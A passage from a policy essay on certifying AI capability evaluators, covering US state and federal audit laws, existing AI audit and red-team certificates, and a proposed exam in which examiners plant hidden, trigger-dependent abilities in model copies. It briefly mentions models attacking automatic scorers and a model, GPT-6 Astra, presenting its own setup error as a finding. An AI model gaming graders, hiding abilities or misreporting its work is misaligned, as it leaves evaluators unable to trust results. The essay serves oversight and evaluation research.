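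This wording seems to favour established firms. An accounting firm that hired a few AI safety experts last year has the required experience. The self-taught specialist working alone may have more expertise but has never employed anyone else with it. The virologist would be of little help to either, since knowing about viruses isn't technical expertise in the safety of AI models.

The auditor's job is also quite different from a dangerous-capability evaluation. The auditor checks whether the company has written, published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and assesses its internal controls. A clean audit would be only weak evidence that the model is safe, though it would be good evidence that the company is well organized. A competent financial auditor could find out whether the company ran every test it promised, but would be much less likely to notice that the company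 had given the model too small a token budget in those tests.

The auditor's report must name the people involved and describe their methods and conflicts of interest. The company must publish the report, though it can redact material for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports rarely disclose evaluators' backgrounds, so names would at least let people build a public record.

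Other rules may slow down learning. Companies can limit note-taking and make auditors read documents on the premises. Some restrictions are sensible when the material could help an attacker, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it harder to train new auditors.

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. This gives companies and auditors more time, but the law's audit section does not provide for training anyone during the delay.

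### California registers auditors and designates a few

California enacted both of its laws on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 bans unregistered people from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who only tests what a model can do may not be conducting a covered audit, and so may not need to register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) provides the law's text and drafting history.

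To register, auditors describe their services in up to 500 words, list any certificates they hold, and explain the basis for any claims about how accurate or valid their methods are. They don't take an exam. The state must also publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement, which is wise because customers could easily assume it is one.

Licensed accountants also register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence when they do assurance work under their profession's standards. If the state agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

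There is a reasonable case for this, because accountants' standards already forbid them from taking on work they aren't competent to do, and they have long experience of checking internal controls. But the Board of Accountancy would have to judge whether someone was competent to audit an AI system, and it has no obvious way to do so. Fractionated expertise is also a risk, because an accountant can be excellent at checking records but know little about AI models.

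The law is stricter about people who move between companies and auditors. A person can't audit a company if they had significant responsibility there for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. They also can't negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions would have stopped auditors from taking a job there for a year after the audit, but legislators dropped this. A ban might have discouraged scarce specialists from becoming auditors, but without one, an auditor can still hope for a job offer from the company soon after the audit.

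SB 813 creates the more selective status of IVO. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must develop the criteria for this status by the start of 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks and identify suitable metrics and methods, whether it has enough technical experts, and how it handles conflicts of interest. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Kalkar and colleagues write that would-be IVOs must be designated by 2028, but the law's deadline applies to the criteria, so California could name its first IVO later.

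No developer has to use an IVO. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Under an early version of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, courts would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless someone showed otherwise. That would have brought evaluators more customers and given developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

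The agency may not have enough expertise to judge applicants, so it must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consulting competitors gives the agency inside knowledge without making it depend on a single company, but doesn't correct for assumptions that all the companies share or for their common interest in avoiding expensive tests.

### Industry's opposite objections

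In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations said they wanted auditors to have "appropriate certification confirming their credentials", and called the existing supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, quotes the letter.

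In Europe, the industry paper opposed detailed credentials because standards for measuring evaluators' ability did not exist yet. In California, the business groups opposed the bill partly because auditors did not have credentials. Each argument is reasonable alone, but a legislature that accepted both would have to wait for credentials before requiring audits and for better evidence before creating credentials. Because much of that evidence would come from the audits, the legislature could wait a very long time.

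### Other states and the federal proposals

Connecticut's pilot is smaller. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state can approve up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Five organisations is few enough for officials to study each one closely, as the flying clubs did with the first pilots, though a good evaluation is harder to observe than a safe landing. Virginia has only asked a commission to study whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an organisation's methods became obsolete, which is sensible in a field that changes this quickly.

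The FRONTIER Act, also known as the FRONTIER AI Act, would require outside assessment nationwide. Its sponsors took it from a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That draft would have had CAISI license the IVOs, but the FRONTIER Act would give the job to an Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in October 2026 Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as only introduced.

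The bill leaves most of the difficult decisions until later. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists rules that the Under Secretary would have to write, including how IVOs apply, what their assessments must contain and when they lose their licence. It also notes that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions. The new office would therefore have to hire from the same small pool as the IVOs to find people who can recognise good evaluators.

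The number of evaluators needed may be manageable. Suppose the bill covered eight developers and required two assessments a year for each, or 16 in total. If a team of six took three months over each assessment, it could do four a year, so four teams, or 24 people, would be enough. If the law instead required a separate assessment for each of five models a year from every developer, the 40 assessments would require 60 people. Lawmakers can therefore greatly change the size of any shortage by choosing how often to require assessments.

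BillTrack50 adds that the bill would override some state laws on auditing AI developers, so Illinois's rule might not last. If Congress were slow to pass the bill and the Department of Commerce were slow to write its regulations, companies could spend years without a compulsory state or federal audit. Illinois's law avoids a similar gap by letting a company follow federal rules instead only if the state finds them at least equivalent, including on independent audits.

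### Anthropic's draft without licences

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe the threshold as a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

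In June, Anthropic had recommended "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators", according to the California committee's analysis. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also compared the regulation the company wanted to aircraft regulation. The October draft doesn't necessarily contradict this, since one can explore licensing and decide to wait.

Waiting to license evaluators has some merit. A licence written today would probably rely on degrees and years of experience, because those are easy to check, and could exclude people like the elicitation specialist. Without a licence, new evaluators could enter the field and prove themselves by finding what others missed.

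But the draft would also leave a lot to evaluators' judgement. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which would probably depend on expert witnesses. Judges would then have to decide case by case who counted as an expert. Courts accepted bite-mark examiners this way for decades, and those examiners at least had a certificate that judges could question. A company could also hire impressive witnesses of its own.

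Neither the EU Code nor the evaluator rules in the Californian and Illinois laws require evaluators to show their skill on a case with a known answer. California could add such a test, because SB 813 leaves the criteria to the agency. Before designating an organisation, the agency could check whether it can find a hidden ability in a model.

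## Proposed certificates for AI evaluators and the skills they would test

When Kalkar and colleagues proposed a certificate for AI evaluators in November 2026, nobody had written criteria for certifying them or set up an institution to do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* had proposed a broader system of accreditation that January. Meanwhile, professional associations and training companies sell certificates in AI governance, AI auditing and attacking AI systems. An employer or government that needs a qualified evaluator soon may accept one of these, so it matters which skills they test.

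### Tiers, endorsements and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, is about auditing whole companies, and dangerous-capability evaluation is one part of this. Its accreditation programme would work like this:

1. Everyone with accreditation would have shown basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics.
2. People could add endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, information security or biosecurity.
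3. Organisations could earn accreditation through their accredited staff and their systems for managing quality.
4. People without accreditation could still work on audits, but only in limited roles such as technical analysis.

The endorsements are sensible because evaluators can be expert in one area and not another. A biosecurity endorsement wouldn't imply any skill at breaking into networks. But a single endorsement in capability evaluation would still combine two different skills, elicitation and risk inference.

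The fourth rule would let newcomers learn on real audits and let the self-taught elicitation specialist from the earlier example contribute without a certificate. However, the person with the rarest skill might then work under an accredited auditor who can't tell whether the elicitation was any good.

Brundage and his co-authors also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The new body would set standards, inspect auditors' work, fine them for serious violations and have the power to revoke their accreditation. A government would have final approval of the standards, but the body could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete for scarce experts.

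One way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. This would catch carelessness, such as a token budget that was far too small, but would be less likely to catch mistakes that both auditors learned from the same people.

Some of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for early accreditation. The history of grandfathering is a reason to scrutinize rules that incumbents help write. However, the paper notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it, and it recommends that people from outside the AI and auditing industries have significant representation on the oversight body's board.

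### A certificate that depends on proficiency tests

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a credential called "Certified Evaluation Professional". They think experienced evaluators should be able to show that they can design an evaluation, apply methods properly, interpret results, and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. Independent proficiency tests, blind where feasible, would check these skills.

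Recognising weak evidence is probably the most useful of the four skills, and it isn't hard to test. For example, an examiner could give candidates the records of ten failed attempts in which the model ran out of tokens. The correct answer is that the attempts show little about the model's ability. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when it presented its own setup error to Epoch AI as a finding.

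An organisation that wanted to become an IVO would eventually need staff with up-to-date certificates. No organisation could qualify if a government imposed this rule today, so Kalkar and colleagues want to phase requirements in. At first, the designating body would check what it can already verify, such as technical expertise, subject knowledge and written procedures for managing quality. It would require validated methods once they exist. It would also review a mixture of evaluations, including some chosen at random, some with high stakes and some that had drawn credible complaints. An organisation with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments while the body reconsidered its status.

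Under this plan, a mistake in the original designation matters less because the body keeps reviewing the organisation's work. West Virginia's medical board never had to re-examine the doctors it admitted on the basis of ten years' practice. However, the reviewers would have to come from the same small pool as the evaluators.

The suggested model for the certificate is an existing AI governance certificate, which is an odd match for proficiency tests because its exam is entirely multiple-choice.

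### What the existing certificates test

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) runs that certificate, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). According to IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, candidates have 2.75 hours to answer 100 questions, some based on scenarios. IAPP sets the pass mark after a trial period, and a board of experts reviews each question. The certificate's accreditation by an outside body requires IAPP to keep its exam and training departments separate, so instructors can't see the questions or coach students on them.

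A certificate for evaluators could usefully copy these arrangements, but not the exam. The AIGP covers how organisations develop, use and manage AI responsibly, and candidates never have to get a model to do anything. Adding written questions about evaluation wouldn't fully test that skill, since emergency physicians' written scores only weakly predicted how well they managed simulated patients.

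ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* divides the exam's 90 questions among governance and risk (33%), AI operations (46%), and audit tools and techniques (21%). The questions are multiple-choice and candidates have two and a half hours, according to Global Knowledge's *AAIA Exam ISACA Cerification*.

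"Testing techniques for AI solutions" is one of seven topics in the operations section, and would account for about six questions if ISACA divided the section evenly. ISACA also lists 23 tasks that the exam covers. The task closest to a capability evaluation is evaluating models to make sure that AI products are "aligned to business objectives, policies, and procedures", a standard that a model could meet and still be able to help someone make a weapon.

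OffSec, a cybersecurity training company, offers the OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI) certificate. The course syllabus covers attacks on AI agents, the data sources that AI systems consult and the computers that run those systems (OffSec, 2026). In the practical exam, candidates have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network and another 24 hours to submit a report.

The exam network has ten machines, two of which have no planted weakness. Candidates need 75 out of 100 points to pass. The scoring rules in OffSec's exam guide imply that five AI-focused machines carry 75 points and the other three scored machines carry 25. Candidates must therefore earn at least 50 points by attacking AI systems.

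| Evaluation step | AIGP | AAIA | OSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | General knowledge of AI risks | Knowledge of threats to AI systems | Practical work on ways into a network |
| Task design | Knowledge at most | A few questions on testing techniques | No, OffSec designs the tasks |
| Elicitation | No practical work | No practical work | Partly, through attacks on AI systems and the use of AI tools |
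| Grading | Knowledge at most | Knowledge of evidence and sampling | No, OffSec checks the answers |
| Risk inference | Knowledge of managing risks | Knowledge of risks to an organisation | No |
| Reporting | Knowledge at most | Knowledge of audit reports | A full written report |
| Containment | Knowledge at most | Knowledge of responding to incidents | Very little, OffSec provides a separate lab |

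ISO/IEC 42006 isn't in the table because it is an international standard with no exam for individuals. ISO (2025) describes it as extra requirements for bodies that certify "AI management systems", the policies and processes organisations use to manage AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that, because the market is new, the standard specifies how much expertise each role needs. An ISO draft has sections on auditors' knowledge and experience, and on how long audits should take.

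Under the standard, an accreditor checks a certification body, which then checks a company. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a form India's accreditor uses near the start of the process. The certification body lists the document that addresses each requirement, and the accreditor's team reviews the answers. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a certification body has proper procedures, but everyone involved could do their job well without learning what the company's models can do.

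### Passing without being able to evaluate

Someone could pass the AIGP or AAIA exam without having elicited a capability from a model. This isn't a defect, because neither certificate is presented as a test of that skill. But a customer or official who sees "AI audit" on a certificate may wrongly assume that the holder can find out whether a model is dangerous.

The AAIA would also exclude good evaluators. ISACA requires candidates to hold its IT auditing certificate or one of several accounting and internal audit qualifications, so neither the virologist nor the elicitation specialist from the earlier example could take the exam.

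OSAI is a more interesting case because OffSec strongly encourages candidates to use AI throughout the exam and warns that those who don't will probably find it extremely hard. Getting useful work out of an AI assistant is close to elicitation. But candidates only need enough help to break in, and a skilled hacker can make up for using the assistant poorly. An evaluator needs to know how much the person and the AI each contributed, and the score doesn't show this.

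The exam also gives no points for the two machines without weaknesses, which OffSec includes for realism. A candidate who correctly decides that there is nothing to find on them only saves time. AI evaluators have to make a similar judgement whenever a model keeps failing, and an OSAI holder might be poor at it despite being very good at finding weaknesses.

The reporting standard is different too. OffSec wants reports detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack by copying and pasting. That is a good test of honesty and care, but an evaluator who published an equally detailed report about a biological weapon would create a new danger.

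Each certificate is still useful for some of the work:

- An AIGP holder could help a company write its policy on when to test models and who sees the results.
- An AAIA holder could do much of an Illinois audit, which checks whether a company followed its own safety plan.
- An OSAI holder could help to build a simulated network, or attack an automatic scorer before a model does.
- A company that holds a certificate under the management standard has some outside evidence that it runs its AI processes in an orderly way.

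### A test with a planted ability

A better exam for elicitation would use models whose abilities the examiner already knows. OffSec can mark its exam because it planted the weaknesses. An examiner could similarly plant abilities in AI models and see whether candidates find them. It could work like this:

1. The examiner chooses a harmless but unusual ability, such as solving puzzles in an invented code.
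2. The examiner trains this ability into six of ten copies of a model, so that it appears only when someone provides the right tools or asks in the right way.
3. The other four copies get a similar amount of training on something irrelevant. Otherwise candidates could just look for signs that somebody had altered the model.
4. Every candidate gets the same access, time and token budget.
5. Candidates report which copies have the ability and give their evidence.

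Suppose that the pass standard is finding at least five of the six planted abilities and wrongly reporting an ability in at most one of the other four copies. (A candidate could make that mistake by giving a model too much help, or by taking a lucky guess for a skill.) If the results for each copy are independent, the chances of passing are:

| Candidate | Finds a planted ability | Wrongly reports an ability | Chance of passing |
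|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 90% of the time | 10% of the time | 84% |
| Mediocre | 60% | 20% | 19% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 3% |

The skilled candidate has an 88.6% chance of finding enough abilities and a 94.8% chance of avoiding too many false reports, so the chance of doing both is about 84% (0.886 × 0.948). Ten models are enough to exclude nearly everyone who guesses, but not to separate skilled candidates from mediocre ones reliably. If a fifth of the applicants were skilled and the rest were mediocre, nearly half of those who passed would be mediocre.

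Construct validity is also a problem, because a planted ability may not behave like one a model learned in ordinary training. It might be unusually hard to find, or unusually easy once someone guesses the trick. Candidates who prepared for the exam could become experts at finding planted abilities but still be only average at the actual job.

A partial solution is to add an unaltered public model that several strong teams have already worked on. The examiner would compare the performance a candidate gets from it with the best anyone has achieved. Nobody knows the model's true limit, but a candidate who gets half the performance others got with the same budget has clearly missed something. A candidate who beats the best previous result has shown exceptional skill, and the examiner can raise the standard for the next group.

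The certificate should also state what kind of model access and how much time the candidate had during the exam. A candidate who does well when able to inspect a model's internals might struggle on a job that allows only queries. Results from three relaxed days may not predict how the same person would perform in the week before a release.

Even a perfect exam of this kind would not test threat modelling, since the examiner tells candidates which ability to look for. It would also not test risk inference, because finding all six abilities does not show that a candidate can judge how much a real attacker would benefit.

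### How often to renew a certificate

Kalkar and colleagues cite an estimate that leading AI companies release a model about every two months on average. Existing certificates have much longer renewal periods.

| Certificate | Renewal period | What holders must do | Releases by one leading company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | Two years | 20 hours of continuing education, or retake the exam | About 12 |
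| AAIA | Three years | 30 hours, with at least 10 each year | About 18 |
| OSAI+ | Three years | One of three continuing education options | About 18 |
| OSAI | Never | Nothing | No limit |

According to OffSec, candidates who pass its exam receive both the OSCP and the OSCP+, but only the OSCP+ expires. An employer who doesn't distinguish between the two could hire someone in 2036 based on an exam passed in 2026.

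The activities that count as continuing education are also undemanding. IAPP (2025) gives an hour's credit for each hour at its conferences, with no maximum, so 20 hours of attendance is enough. Reading 40 pages also earns an hour, up to a limit of five. Someone with both an AI certificate and a privacy certificate can count the same hours towards both. ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* at least requires the hours to be about AI, and holders must keep up their original auditing or accounting qualification. Neither association requires holders who complete their hours to show that they can still do the work.

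This may be good enough for governance, since laws and company policies don't change completely every two months. Elicitation skills probably go out of date faster. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a release every two months, and that each time 5% of the certificate holders who still meet the standard fall below it. About 86% would still meet it after six months (0.95^3), 54% after two years, and 40% after three years.

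The number of releases is only a rough guide, because many new models can be evaluated with existing methods. A change such as the move from chatbots to agents matters much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an audit's conclusions should lapse when their assumptions stop being true, for example because the company has changed the model. A certificate could likewise name the type of model and tools that the holder has worked with, and lapse when evaluators mostly use something else.

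Somebody would have to decide when that had happened, and certificate holders would have a reason to argue that it hadn't. A short practical retest on a fixed schedule is simpler. If the profession had 200 people and each spent three days on a test twice a year, the tests would take 1,200 working days a year, about the same as the work of five full-time evaluators. Writing new tests would take more time, but the total seems reasonable for a job in which missing one capability could be very serious.

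### Whether to certify evaluators now

The British government has decided to wait before certifying AI assurance professionals. Under its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a consortium will first write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires, then work towards certifying or registering professionals. The consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, started work in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

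The roadmap is even more cautious about certifying organisations. It considers the market still too young to "develop generalisable requirements" for this (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* gives a similar reason for not relying on accreditation: there are few technical standards to assess companies against, and the existing ones are narrow.

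There are good arguments for this order. An exam written too early may test the wrong skill, as happened with programmers, and everyone who paid for the certificate then has a reason to defend it. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that standards usually take years to update while AI changes within months, and that people who have to meet a target often stop caring about what it was supposed to measure.

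It is also hard to validate an exam statistically in a small profession. Suppose 60 evaluators take a trial exam, and their scores correlate at 0.3 with how well they later find hidden capabilities. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.51, so the exam might be nearly useless or quite good. A board that insisted on strong evidence could wait a long time for enough evaluators to take the exam.

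But people still judge evaluators in the meantime. An auditor who registers in California with nothing else to list can put down a governance certificate, and the EU's Code lets companies count doctorates and years of experience. Even a rough practical test is stronger evidence of skill at elicitation than these credentials.

Building an exam is also slow. Emergency physicians took more than five years to go from hiring testing specialists to giving the first real exam, partly because of the fight over recognising the specialty. At the same pace, a project that began in December 2026 would produce an exam in early 2032, four years after Illinois starts to require audits. The first full trial would not come until the end of 2029.

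It therefore makes sense to start testing evaluators now and delay the certificates. Organisations could take part in trials with planted abilities and publish their results, along with the date, the type of model and the access they had. Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to be required to pay into a pooled fund that would give grants for proficiency tests, among other things. The grants would help small teams that can't afford to build tests themselves.

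A customer could learn more from a result such as "found five of six planted abilities in three days, using queries only" than from a certificate, because the result is a fairly precise claim about what a team can do. Published results would also become a kind of credential, and teams would practise for the tests, so the examiners would need new models and new abilities each time. If teams with good results also found capabilities that others had missed, a board would have a reason to issue a certificate in elicitation, but still no such reason to issue one in judging catastrophic risk.
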